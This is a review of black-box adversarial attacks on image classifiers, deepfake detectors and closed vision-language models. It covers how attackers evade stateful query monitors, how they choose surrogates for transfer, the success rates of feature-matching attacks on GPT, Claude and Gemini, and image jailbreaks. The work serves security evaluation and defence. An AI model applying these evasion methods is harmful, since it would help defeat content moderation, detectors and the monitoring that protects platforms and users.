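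With searches of this kind, Debenedetti and colleagues cut the number of flagged queries in RayS by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5, but needed 2.1 to 3.4 times as many harmless ones. They also used the method to evade a commercial detector of sexual and other unsuitable images. The original RayS had 2.2 times as many queries flagged there.

The trade-off was much worse for HopSkipJump. The version that limits the overall length of the change normally made 953 flagged queries and 799 harmless ones. The cautious variant cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but multiplied harmless queries by 350 to 1,400. At the lower end of both ranges, the attacker avoids about 318 flagged queries but sends about 279,000 more harmless ones. This is worthwhile only if one flagged query is at least as bad for the attacker as nearly 900 harmless ones.

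Eykholt and colleagues object that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender. But an attacker on a large public platform could spread a hundred flags over many disposable accounts.

### Watching for similar queries

A defender can also watch for the attacker's search, since most query attacks send many slightly different versions of the same input. In 2019 Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed a detector that reduces each query to a short list of numbers and compares it with the same user's earlier queries. Several close matches raise an alarm, even if the filter accepted every input. Blacklight, the monitor that Eykholt and colleagues flooded with harmless queries, works similarly.

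A larger memory would make flooding harder, but the attacker can also change the search. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), Feng and colleagues first sent test queries to learn how different two inputs had to be to avoid an alarm. They then adjusted the attack's nudges and steps to stay just beyond that distance. Against several monitors, this raised success rates from close to zero to nearly 100%. The attacker needs more queries and some sign that the monitor has reacted, such as a rejected request or a closed account, so a monitor that raises alarms silently would be harder to study.

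Papernot and colleagues pointed out that several users could split the queries among themselves. This defeats a monitor that keeps a separate history for each account. A monitor with a shared history would catch such a group, but it would have to compare each query with everyone else's traffic.

Monitoring could also interfere with the kind of surrogate training Papernot and colleagues used, because each new training input is an altered copy of an earlier one.

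### Starting from a transferred example

Suya and colleagues combined transfer with a score-based search. The attacker crafts an example on local surrogates and sends it to the target. If it works, the attack has used only one query. If it fails, the attacker starts the search from that example instead of from the original image. They expected that an example that fools the surrogates would often be close to the target's boundary, even if it had not crossed it.

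Let q be the number of queries that a search from the original image would need, p the share of examples that transfer immediately, and r the share of the normal search that remains after a failed transfer. The average cost is then about

1 + (1 − p) · r · q.

If half the examples transfer and the rest need half the usual search, an attack that normally takes 1,000 queries takes 251 on average, a saving of about 75%. These numbers are invented, but in the researchers' experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the combined method similarly cut average queries against ordinary models by more than 75%. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, transfer alone succeeded 3.4% of the time, while the combined attack nearly always succeeded. With so few immediate successes, any saving there must come almost entirely from better starting points.

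They tried two other ways to combine the methods. Retraining the surrogates on the target's answers collected during the search was not generally useful. Guiding the search with the surrogates' gradients did not help either, because those gradients were almost at right angles to the target's. This result seems to conflict with the explanation that attacks transfer because the models' gradients agree. But a gradient at a single point can be very noisy, and an attack that takes many steps on several models may still find a direction that the models share.

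An attacker who has many possible inputs and needs only some of them to work can save even more queries. A spammer with 100 versions of an advertisement, for example, may need only ten to get through, no matter which ten. Suya and colleagues' attacker ranks the inputs and starts with those that look easiest. Getting 10 successes out of 100 ImageNet photographs this way took over 70% fewer queries than attacking them in random order. Average query counts per input therefore overstate the difficulty for this kind of attacker, and are more relevant to someone who must disguise one particular image.

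The combined attack assumes that the target returns full scores and that the attacker already has surrogate models for the task. Suya and colleagues expected that better starting points would also help label-only attacks, but they did not test this.

### A proof that the attack will succeed

A transferred example may simply fail, and a query search may run out of attempts. Chistyakova and Pautov claim to offer more, a method that provably finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds. It works on one image at a time:

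1. Choose the 300 or so available images that most resemble the original, and ask the target to label them.
2. Train a small surrogate on the answers.
3. Craft an adversarial example on the surrogate and send it to the target.
4. If the target is not fooled, add the failed example and the target's label to the training data, retrain the surrogate, and search again in a smaller region around the failed example.

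Each new attempt must be closer to the previous one, by a factor t that is slightly below 1. If the perturbation budget is ε, the distance between attempts after n rounds is at most tⁿ⁻¹ · ε. Let γ be the fastest rate at which the surrogate's scores can change, and let κ be its minimum margin on its training data (half the gap between its two highest scores). The proof guarantees success once

tⁿ⁻¹ · ε ≤ κ / γ.

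At that point two successive attempts are so close together that the surrogate must give them the same label. This label is wrong, because the later attempt fools the surrogate. The surrogate learned its label for the earlier attempt from the target, so the target must have misclassified that attempt too. The attacker therefore already had a working adversarial example.

The number of rounds depends heavily on the surrogate. With ε at 0.125 and t at 0.99, as in the experiments, and κ assumed to be 0.1, the proof would require about 250 rounds if γ were 10 and about 480 if γ were 100. But the tests usually allowed only 500 queries, which leaves 200 queries after the first 300 images.

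The proof also assumes that the attacker can find an example that fools the surrogate in every round. If the target keeps giving the right answer, the retrained surrogate must also label the last failed example correctly, with a margin, while the search region shrinks around that example. Eventually the region is too small to contain anything that the surrogate gets wrong, and the assumption fails. This must happen if the target has no adversarial example within the budget. The theorem therefore guarantees that either the target makes a mistake or the attacker runs out of examples that fool the surrogate. Chistyakova and Pautov describe the assumption as practically verifiable, and list reducing the method's dependence on it as future work.

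In the paper's ImageNet tests, the method succeeded on all 100 photographs for both ResNet-50 and ViT-B, using about 490 queries on each. When ResNet-50 returned only labels, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.153, less than half of HopSkipJump's 0.361 for a similar number of queries. These results make it a strong practical attack on undefended models. But in three of the four ImageNet settings, the average change exceeded 0.125, the radius of the search region, so many of these successes lie outside the region covered by the proof.

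## How often transfer succeeds, and what the attacker must know

An attacker without the target's weights may know its architecture, its training data, both or neither. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a RAND report for the US Department of Defense, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a small convolutional network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, and it classified 73% of unaltered images correctly. They then used the fast gradient sign method to alter 10,000 images not used in its training. An attacker without the weights trained a surrogate network, which had a different architecture from the target's if the attacker didn't know the architecture.

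| What the attacker had | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

An attacker who knew nothing lost only ten of the 65 points. Knowing only the architecture added three points, knowing only the training data added two, and knowing both added eight. The one-point difference between architecture and data means little, because retraining the networks from new random weights might reverse it.

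To test whether the strong result for the ignorant attacker was an artifact of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues blurred the images used to train that attacker's surrogate, imitating an attacker with a different camera. The target's accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%. They suggest that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that both sides end up with similar models. The attacker's "own" data also seem to have come from CIFAR-10, which would make the models even more similar. The architectures may not have differed much either. The main text gives the target 64 hidden layers and the surrogate 32, but an endnote describes a three-layer network.

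The choice of attack probably also narrowed the gap between white-box and transferred attacks. An attacker with the weights could probably push the target's accuracy close to zero by using a many-step attack. Extra steps might help a transferred attack less, because they can overfit the adversarial examples to the surrogate.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that revealing a model's details gave the attacker only a minor advantage here, though they expect the advantage to vary from case to case. They still advise the department to protect its weights and training data, because an attacker without them must first collect and label images and train a model.

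### When the surrogate is a poor match

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, tested surrogates that matched their targets less well. They had been trying to attack large technology companies' models through the public interfaces, but found that they did not know how to train a surrogate, because they did not know what data a company had used, which architecture it had chosen, or how many examples of each class the data contained. DUMB stands for these three unknowns: dataset source, model architecture and balance.

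They built three tasks with two classes each: bicycles and motorcycles, cats and dogs, and men and women. For each task they collected one set of photographs through Bing and another through Google, removed duplicates and errors, and kept 10,000 images per set. They trained three older network designs (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11) on each set at four levels of class balance, from 50/50 to 20/80, which gave 24 models per task and 72 in total. They used every model as both surrogate and target for seven standard attacks, and also tried six crude edits, such as blurring, inverting the colours or covering part of the image with a black square. In total they ran 12,960 tests.

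A mismatch in architecture reduced success rates the most. The standard attacks worked much better when the surrogate and target had the same architecture, and most of them nearly always failed when the architectures differed. The best of the seven attacks was TI-FGSM, which blurs the gradient and was the only one designed specifically to transfer. On the task with men and women, its success rate was close to 100% in four of the eight possible combinations of match and mismatch.

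The crude edits need no surrogate. Alecci and colleagues compared each one with each standard attack under all eight combinations, for a total of 336 comparisons per task. The crude edit did better in 79 comparisons for bicycles and motorcycles, 81 for cats and dogs, and 101 for men and women. In most of these cases, the surrogate and target had different architectures. An attacker who cannot guess the target's architecture and does not mind a visible change may gain little from computing gradients. The black square worked best of the six edits, but it also altered the picture most.

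When the target was trained on four times as many images of one class as of the other, attacks easily made the rare class look like the common one but rarely did the reverse. Presumably, a model trained on such data already favours the common class. This should worry makers of security filters, because malware and hate speech are usually the rare class in a filter's training data, and attackers want the filter to mistake them for the common, harmless class.

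The evidence on data source is weaker. Alecci and colleagues compared attacks from surrogates trained on Bing data against targets trained on Google data with attacks in the opposite direction. The distributions of success rates differed for men and women but almost overlapped for cats and dogs. Confusingly, they report the statistically significant difference for cats and dogs. The comparison shows only that one direction may be easier than the other. Measuring how much the wrong data lowers success rates would require comparing matched sources with mismatched ones.

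Attacks transferred better on tasks where the target models were less accurate on unmodified inputs. They transferred poorly when the task was telling bicycles from motorcycles, which the models did almost perfectly, and well when it was telling men from women, where the models made more mistakes. Three tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense if inputs near the boundary between classes need only a small change to be misclassified.

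Demontis and colleagues found that simpler models make better surrogates, which Alecci and colleagues also question. Their own results are hard to interpret. They call ResNet the most effective surrogate, yet describe the success rates of attacks crafted on it as relatively low. ResNet is also the smallest of their three designs, with 11 million weights against 132 million for VGG, so its success as a surrogate would support Demontis and colleagues. Alecci and colleagues cite better evidence from *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, a 2022 study in which Mao and colleagues attacked commercial image-recognition services. By their account, it found that attacks crafted on simpler surrogates did not necessarily transfer better and that no architecture was best overall.

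### Sixty deepfake detectors

Mamede and colleagues studied 60 deepfake detectors and found that transfer depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. They crafted adversarial versions of 2,000 fake faces on each detector and tested them on the other 59, giving 3,540 pairs of surrogate and target for each attack. AutoAttack's transfer improved most when the surrogate and target shared a network design, and CW-EOT's when they shared pretraining and training data.

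The table gives the share of fakes that a detector had caught before the attack and then accepted as real, averaged over the targets. "Less similar" excludes surrogates that had the target's exact design or were trained on all of the target's fake images.

| Which surrogate's example counts | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself (white-box) | 99.78% | 99.96% | – |
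| Average over the 59 other detectors | 7.21% | 19.52% | – |
| Best of the 59 for each image | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |
| Best of the less similar detectors for each image | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |

The average in the second row understates the risk to the detectors, partly because it includes many surrogates that a sensible attacker would avoid. Under AutoAttack, for example, success averaged 12% between detectors with the same pretraining and only 2% or 3% between those with different pretraining. The average also doesn't account for different surrogates fooling a detector on different images. If three surrogates each fool the target on a different 10 images out of 100, the average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who can choose the right surrogate for each image succeeds on 30 of them.

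The "best" rows describe an attacker who always picks the right surrogate and attack, which requires feedback from the target. With 59 surrogates and two attacks, the attacker might have to submit 118 versions of a single fake. The restricted pool has 30 or 40 surrogates, depending on the target, so the attacker might still need 60 or 80 versions. Mamede and colleagues present the figures in the "best" rows as upper bounds on what an attacker could achieve with the available surrogates.

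Even the restricted pool includes surrogates with the same pretraining as the target, the similarity that helped the attacker most under CW-EOT. The 64.48% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to the risk for a company that adapts a public model, but it may overstate the risk for one that trains its own from scratch.

An attacker who submits one well-chosen example should do better than the average and much worse than the best case. Under CW-EOT, success averaged 27% to 33% when the surrogate's pretraining matched the target's, and 21% to 37% when their training data matched. These averages include detectors that differed in other ways, so a surrogate that matched on both would probably succeed more often.

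Mamede and colleagues found that the match between surrogate and target mattered, but no type of detector was clearly the better surrogate in general. An attacker therefore cannot choose a surrogate by type alone. The study tested whether transformers fooled convolutional networks more often than the reverse, and made similar comparisons for pretraining and training data. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Mao and colleagues reportedly reached a similar conclusion for commercial services.

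The detectors were also mediocre, which could have made them easier to fool. A detector that guessed would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image 50% of the time. These detectors averaged 75.3% on a mixture of fakes and 62.6% when the images came from a different collection. They reached 93.1% on the one type of fake they had been trained to catch.

### Why the rates disagree

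Some of the disagreement comes from how studies calculate success. RAND's attacker with no knowledge reduced accuracy from 73% to 18%. A study could report this as a 55-point fall, as a success rate of at least 75% (55/73) on images the target had classified correctly, or as 85% (55/65) of the fall caused by an attacker with the weights. Mamede and colleagues report success on inputs the target had classified correctly, which is the easiest measure to compare across studies.

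Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *STYLEAT*, provide another comparison, from face recognition. The system checks whether two photographs show the same person, and the attacker edits one of them so that the system fails to match them. The attacker uses an image generator to change features such as age, pose or lighting. The researchers tried two such attacks, BoundStyle and DiffPrivate, on seven models and 372 pairs of photographs from two collections, LFW and VGG-Face. They also calculated how much of each attack's white-box success survived transfer. Multiplying that share by the average white-box success gives a rough transfer rate:

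| Test | Success with the weights | Share that survives transfer | Success by transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (RAND), no knowledge | At least 89% | 85% | At least 75% |
| Shapira and colleagues, BoundStyle, VGG-Face | 63% | 86% | About 54% |
| Shapira and colleagues, BoundStyle, LFW | 54% | 76% | About 41% |
| Shapira and colleagues, DiffPrivate, VGG-Face | 84% | 68% | About 57% |
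| Shapira and colleagues, DiffPrivate, LFW | 65% | 43% | About 28% |
| Mamede and colleagues, CW-EOT | 99.96% | 20% | 19.52% |
| Mamede and colleagues, AutoAttack | 99.78% | 7% | 7.21% |

The strongest white-box attack does not necessarily transfer best. On LFW, DiffPrivate beat BoundStyle when the attacker had the model's weights but lost to it when the attacker did not. In the deepfake study, CW-EOT and the other attack both succeeded almost every time when the attacker had the weights, but CW-EOT transferred nearly three times as often. A company that ranks threats by white-box tests could therefore prioritize the wrong attack.

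Shapira and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference between their attacks. DiffPrivate adds faint pixel noise along with its visible edits, and noise-removing filters weakened it considerably. The same filters barely affected BoundStyle, which can only make changes that its generator can produce. Noise tuned to one model's weights may not affect another model. CW-EOT may benefit similarly because it looks for changes that survive small rotations and shifts.

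Perturbation budgets differ so much that the rates in the table are not strictly comparable. Mamede and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by 8/255. Alecci and colleagues let most of their attacks change pixels by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, more than nine times as much, as long as the image passed a loose test of overall similarity. Shapira and colleagues' figures come from their largest budgets, at which people also became much worse at telling whether two photographs showed the same person. Strictly speaking, an edit that makes someone unrecognisable to other people is not an adversarial example. Budget has a large effect even when the attacker has the model's weights. On LFW, BoundStyle defeated the ResNet model for 6.5% of pairs at its smallest budget and 60.5% at its largest.

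Most of these experiments also gave the attacker an easy goal. The RAND attacker succeeded with any of nine wrong answers, and the face-recognition attacker only had to avoid being matched. Someone who wants to pass as a particular other person needs a targeted attack, which transfers much less often. Targeted and untargeted attacks are the same when there are only two classes, as in the deepfake study, because there is only one wrong answer.

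Tests on old or undefended targets make transfer look easy and knowing the weights look less valuable than it is. Shapira and colleagues hardened one of their face-recognition models, RepVGG, by adversarial training. DiffPrivate examples crafted on the original model defeated it for 62% of LFW pairs but defeated the hardened version for only 11%, even though the hardened version had the same architecture and was trained from the original's weights. When the attacker had the hardened weights, success rose to 50%. Knowing the weights thus made the attack more than four times as successful, whereas it added little in RAND's test on an undefended network.

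Another common source of inflated transfer rates is training the surrogate on the target's own dataset, which few real attackers have. Using separate data from the same public collection only partly fixes this, because the two sets still share the same kinds of image and labelling habits. Alecci and colleagues collected their two sets from different search engines to avoid this, but then cleaned both by the same rules.

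Researchers can also inflate the success rate by tuning the attack on the target. If they try 20 combinations of surrogate, step size and number of steps, and report the one that fooled the target most often, they have used feedback that the supposed attacker lacks. Mamede and colleagues did something similar in their "best" rows, though openly. Alecci and colleagues avoided the problem by using the attacker's own model to choose each attack's strength.

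A company that wants to know its own risk therefore cannot use a published transfer rate. Cox and Bunzel argue that it also cannot test every combination of surrogate, attack and input, because there are too many. They suggest testing with both similar and dissimilar surrogates: at least one that scores above about 0.55 for similarity to the company's model (on a scale from 0 to 1) and one that scores below about 0.35, and preferably five or more in total. Most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57, so these thresholds are near the ends of the usual range. The company would then use regression to estimate its risk from the results.

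The deepfake results suggest two problems with this plan. Different attacks depend on different similarities, so a score that identifies the dangerous surrogates for one attack may miss them for another. A regression also estimates how often a typical surrogate will succeed, but a persistent attacker will look for the best one. The company should therefore record which inputs each surrogate's attacks succeed on, and count the inputs where at least one surrogate succeeds.

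### From one attempt to a campaign

A low success rate gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.33 and n = 5, this is 1 − 0.67⁵, or about 86%. The table also uses rates close to the two averages in the deepfake study.

| Success per attempt | At least one success in 5 attempts | At least one success in 20 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
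|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 30% | 77% | 42 |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | 14 |
| 33% | 86% | Over 99.9% | 8 |

Real attempts are seldom independent. If a filter always gives the same answer to the same input, a failed example will fail again, and the chance of success stays at 33% however often the attacker sends it. For a more realistic case between these extremes, suppose that half of all targets resist everything the attacker has and that each attempt works 66% of the time on the rest. The average success rate is still 33%, but five attempts now give only about a 50% chance of success, and further attempts barely raise it.

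The deepfake study gives a rough estimate of how correlated failures are. At CW-EOT's average success rate of 19.52%, 59 independent attempts would almost certainly fool the target at least once. In the study, at least one of the 59 attempts succeeded 90.01% of the time, a rate that about 11 independent attempts would reach. For AutoAttack, 59 attempts were as effective as about 34 independent ones. This calculation ignores differences between targets, but it shows that trying many surrogates works well, though each additional one helps less. An attacker would probably gain more by switching to a surrogate with different pretraining or a different design than by slightly changing an attack that has already failed.

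If an attacker loses an account with every failure, they lose about two accounts on average before the first success at a 33% success rate, and about 13 at a 7% rate. A spammer with stolen accounts can tolerate those losses, but for someone who must submit an identity document under a real name, even one failure may be too many.

Correlation between failures matters less when the attacker wants many successes instead of one. A spammer who sends 10,000 altered messages at a 7% success rate can expect 700 to arrive, whether or not the failures are correlated. A company's expected losses also depend on the success rate. The cost model by Raff and colleagues makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that every adversarial input fools an ordinary model. If only 20% do, the cost model overstates the direct losses from those inputs by a factor of five.

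Repetition can also help the defender. Zhang and colleagues consider a vehicle carrying a pattern that hides it from an aerial camera's detector in 99% of video frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector would spot the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, and the vehicle would have only about a 5% chance of staying hidden for ten seconds (0.99³⁰⁰). This assumes that errors in different frames are independent, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that fools the detector in one will often fool it in the next. This correlation improves the vehicle's chance of staying hidden throughout, although it would hurt an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

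## Transfer to large vision-language models

Large vision-language models, which many papers call multimodal large language models or MLLMs, answer questions about images in ordinary text. The best known are commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, whose makers keep the weights private. Even so, a usable surrogate for the part that processes images may be free to download, which could spare an attacker the thousands of queries that training one might take.

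A vision-language model's image encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers called features, and the language model works from these features rather than the picture itself. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that many vision-language models use a public encoder such as CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP on images and captions from the web so that a picture and its caption would have similar features. Makers of closed models seldom disclose their encoders, so outsiders cannot check how closely they resemble the public ones. But these private encoders probably have similar designs and are trained on much of the same web data. If shared features cause transfer, a change that fools several public encoders should often fool a private one too.

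### Matching another picture's features

The attacker picks a second picture that shows what the model should "see", then alters the first picture until an encoder gives the two similar features. If f is the surrogate encoder, x the original picture and x_t the target picture, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximises

cos( f(x + δ), f(x_t) ),

without changing any pixel by more than ε.

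Suppose an encoder represents each picture as two numbers. It encodes a photograph of a dog as (4, 1) and a photograph of a ship as (1, 4), so their cosine similarity is 0.47. The attacker adjusts the dog's pixels until the encoder produces (2, 4), which raises the similarity to 0.98. A language model that receives these numbers will probably describe a ship, although a person still sees a dog.

The attacker does not need to have a copy of the language model, or even know what the user will ask about the picture. But the attack is targeted, and targeted attacks on image classifiers rarely transferred.

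### From Bard to GPT-4.5

Researchers began testing commercial chatbots as soon as the chatbots accepted images. *How Good is Google Bard's Visual Understanding? (2023)* tried four sets of adversarial images and questions on Bard, which Google has since renamed Gemini, and Bard misunderstood all of them. In a larger test later that year, Dong and colleagues made Bard describe images wrongly 22% of the time, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

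Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, reported much higher rates. They paired each of 100 photographs with a target picture and allowed changes of up to 16/255, twice the usual budget. They used three public versions of CLIP as surrogates. At each of 300 steps, the attack took a random crop covering at least half of the altered photograph, enlarged it to full size and moved its features towards the target's. Cropping made the attack put recognisable details of the target into many parts of the photograph. Without cropping, the attack overfitted to the surrogates, matching the target's features better on them but failing more often on the commercial models.

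The attack succeeded on 95% of photographs with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and 78% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 29% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July 2025, Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet that October, and newer models have superseded the rest.

The headline figures also depend on a lenient definition of success. The commercial model wrote captions for the altered photograph and the target picture, and a GPT model rated their similarity from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.3 counted. The judge's instructions describe scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar", so if the target showed a birthday party, a caption about a family dinner might pass. Li and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 photographs and reported the results at several thresholds:

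| Similarity required | Meaning of a score at this level | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Same general theme | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | Same subject, but details missing or seen differently | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | Same subject and core meaning | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | Same subject, very close description | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

The larger sample alone brings the attack's success rate on GPT-4o below 90%. A threshold of 0.5 seems fairest because it requires the right subject but not the same details. At 0.9, even two accurate captions of the same picture might fail. Chance resemblance between captions explains little of the success, since a weak older attack scored only 2% on GPT-4o at the lenient threshold.

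The perturbation budget mattered just as much. With the usual budget of 8/255, the success rate at the lenient threshold was 82% for GPT-4o, 46% for Gemini and 5% for Claude 3.5. At 4/255, the rates fell to 26%, 11% and 1%.

When older attacks failed, the commercial models often gave vague descriptions, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". The share of vague replies ranged from 6% to 76%, depending on the attack and the model. A defender could treat such replies as a sign of an attack, although ordinary bad photographs would also produce them.

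### Adding more surrogates

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much an attacker gains from a larger ensemble. They crafted targeted examples on between one and 64 image classifiers and tested them on others. The success rate roughly followed

success rate = α · log T + C,

where T is the number of surrogates, and α and C depend on the target model and the chosen class. Each doubling of the ensemble therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. If one surrogate gave 10% and each doubling added 8 points, 64 surrogates would give 58%. But the last 8 points would take 32 extra models, whereas the first 8 took only one. The rule must also break down eventually, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

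Averaging the surrogates' gradients did not work well for large ensembles. The gradients pointed in such different directions that they nearly cancelled out, and the attack stalled. Liu and colleagues instead used a method to find changes that affect all the surrogates.

They then used 12 public CLIP encoders to attack commercial models. This table gives the share of altered pictures for which the model's description mentioned the attacker's chosen object:

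| Chosen object | GPT-4o, 8/255 | GPT-4o, 16/255 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 8/255 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 58% | 99% | 56% | 91% |
| Ship | 57% | 91% | 41% | 79% |
| Bird | 56% | 97% | 38% | 80% |
| Deer | 40% | 89% | 37% | 74% |
| Car | 22% | 52% | 18% | 42% |

An attacker who can choose the false object can therefore do far better than one who needs a particular object. The figures for Claude 3.5 also show that the low success of Li and colleagues' attack, which used three surrogates, did not mean the model was safe from transfer. Liu and colleagues had more surrogates, used a different attack and asked only for a simple object, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered most.

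The choice of encoders matters as well as their number. When Li and colleagues removed one of their three encoders, ViT-B/32, the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 fell from 26% to 3%, but its success rate on GPT-4o fell only from 95% to 91%. Removing the largest encoder instead cut the success rate on GPT-4o to 66%. As with the deepfake detectors, no surrogate was best for every target.

### Results on newer models

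Jia and colleagues tested more recent models in 2026, again with changes of up to 16/255. They used five public models to alter 1,000 photographs. Three were versions of CLIP, one was an encoder trained without captions, and one was a small vision-language model. A caption counted as a success if its similarity score was at least 0.5.

The attack matches the photograph's features to those of a target picture, both for the whole image and for small patches. It sorts each picture's patches into ten groups, pairs similar groups across the two pictures, and gives less weight to groups without a good match. At each step, it also averages the gradient over five copies of the photograph, with brightness from a quarter to four times the original and random shifts in colour. This makes the change less dependent on how a particular model prepares its images. In a smaller test, average success fell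 from 85.5% to 67.5% without the brightness and colour changes, and to 69.2% without the patches.

The table includes Li and colleagues' 2025 attack, which Jia and colleagues reran with the five new surrogates. It also includes the better of two later attacks. The results for the last three models come from a further round of tests in August 2026.

| Target model | Li and colleagues' attack | Best later attack | Jia and colleagues' attack |
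|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Newer models do not seem much safer. The success rate of Jia and colleagues' attack fell by seven or eight percentage points from the older GPT and Claude models to the newer ones, but rose slightly for Gemini. The researchers chose the attack's settings by trying several on the earlier models, including the first three in the table. This probably raised the success rates on those models and may explain the small falls. The August results are a cleaner test, and the success rates are still high.

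Claude has also gone from the hardest of the three families to fool to one of the easiest. With the 2025 attack and a threshold of 0.5, the success rate was 61.4% on GPT-4o and 5.5% on Claude 3.5, compared with 28.5% on GPT-5.5 and 53.5% on Claude Opus 4.8. The extra surrogates may explain part of the change, but a buyer can't assume that a company's next model will resist an attack because the last one did. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) likewise reports a higher success rate on Claude 4.7 (76.5%) than on Claude 4.6 (69.2%).

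Measured success rates can still be low when the judge is stricter. With a threshold of 0.9, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports success rates of only 3.8% for GPT-5.4 and 12.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Those rates would matter to someone trying to plant a detailed false description, but most attackers don't need that much detail.

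None of these thresholds measures exactly what an evader wants, which is for the model to miss the forbidden content in a picture. Any harmless description will do. The published rates could therefore be too low, since an attack that fails to make the model report the chosen object may still hide the original one. The rates could also be too high, because Li and colleagues told their judge not to mark a caption down much for extra details, and Liu and colleagues' table includes any mention of the chosen object as a success. If the chosen object were a cat, a reply that described a weapon next to a cat could count as a success in either test, but it would not help the evader. The experiments also used prompts for a general description, while a moderation system would probably use one specifically about weapons.

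Cleaning up the image gave limited protection. Jia and colleagues tried six methods on 100 pairs of pictures, with these average results for six commercial models:

| Treatment of the image | Success of Jia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 80.3% |
| Fewer colour levels | 77.8% |
| Smoothing (total-variation minimisation) | 73.7% |
| ComDefend, a neural network that removes adversarial changes | 61.8% |
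| Median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood | 60.5% |
| DISCO, another cleaning network | 58.7% |

These 100 pairs were easier than average. Without any clean-up, the same attack succeeded on 75.0% of the full 1,000 pairs against the same models, and two older attacks showed a similar gap. The relative drops in success rate are therefore more informative than the rates. DISCO stopped almost a third of the otherwise successful attacks, and JPEG compression stopped about one in sixteen. An attacker who knew about a filter could also add it to the surrogates.

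Researchers are still finding ways to improve transfer. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) argues that earlier attacks overfit their surrogates because they match only features from the encoder's final layer. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) studies universal attacks, in which a single change works on many pictures. If such an attack were reliable, the attacker wouldn't have to craft a separate change for each picture.

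### Why controlling a model is harder

Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, looked for images that would make a model answer requests its developer had trained it to decline, a more ambitious goal than making it misread an image. The images seldom worked on models other than those used to craft them.

The difference may come from which part of the model the attacker has to fool. To make a model describe a ship, the attacker only has to imitate the features of a real ship, which every developer has trained its model to describe correctly. No ordinary photograph makes a model answer requests it would normally refuse, so there is no obvious shared feature to imitate. The attacker has to find an image that happens to make a particular language model behave unusually. Whether it works will depend on how the developer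 connected the encoder to the language model and trained the model to refuse, and companies probably differ more in these choices than in what their encoders learn about ships. Such an image would resemble the adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues found, which do not transfer.

The standard of success also differs. A caption can count as a success if it gets the subject roughly right, but a model that starts to answer a forbidden request may still refuse halfway through.

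Tests on reasoning models fit the idea that the image is misread before the language model does much processing. Li and colleagues found that o1 was about as easy to fool as GPT-4o, and that Claude 3.7 resisted attacks about equally well with and without extended reasoning. They suggest that the reasoning happens only in text and that the reasoning and non-reasoning versions share similar vision components. If the visual features already describe the wrong object, longer reasoning will not correct the error.

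But the negative result is no guarantee, because better methods might improve attacks on refusals. Attacks that caused misperception also transferred poorly at first. In Li and colleagues' comparison, three older methods each succeeded on 9% of pictures or fewer with GPT-4o, while the new attack reached 95%. A fairer comparison of the two kinds of attack would use the same surrogates, targets and perturbation budget for both.

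An attacker may not need to override anything if other software acts on the model's description. For example, if a moderation system approves every picture the model describes as harmless, a wrong description is enough to get a forbidden picture published.

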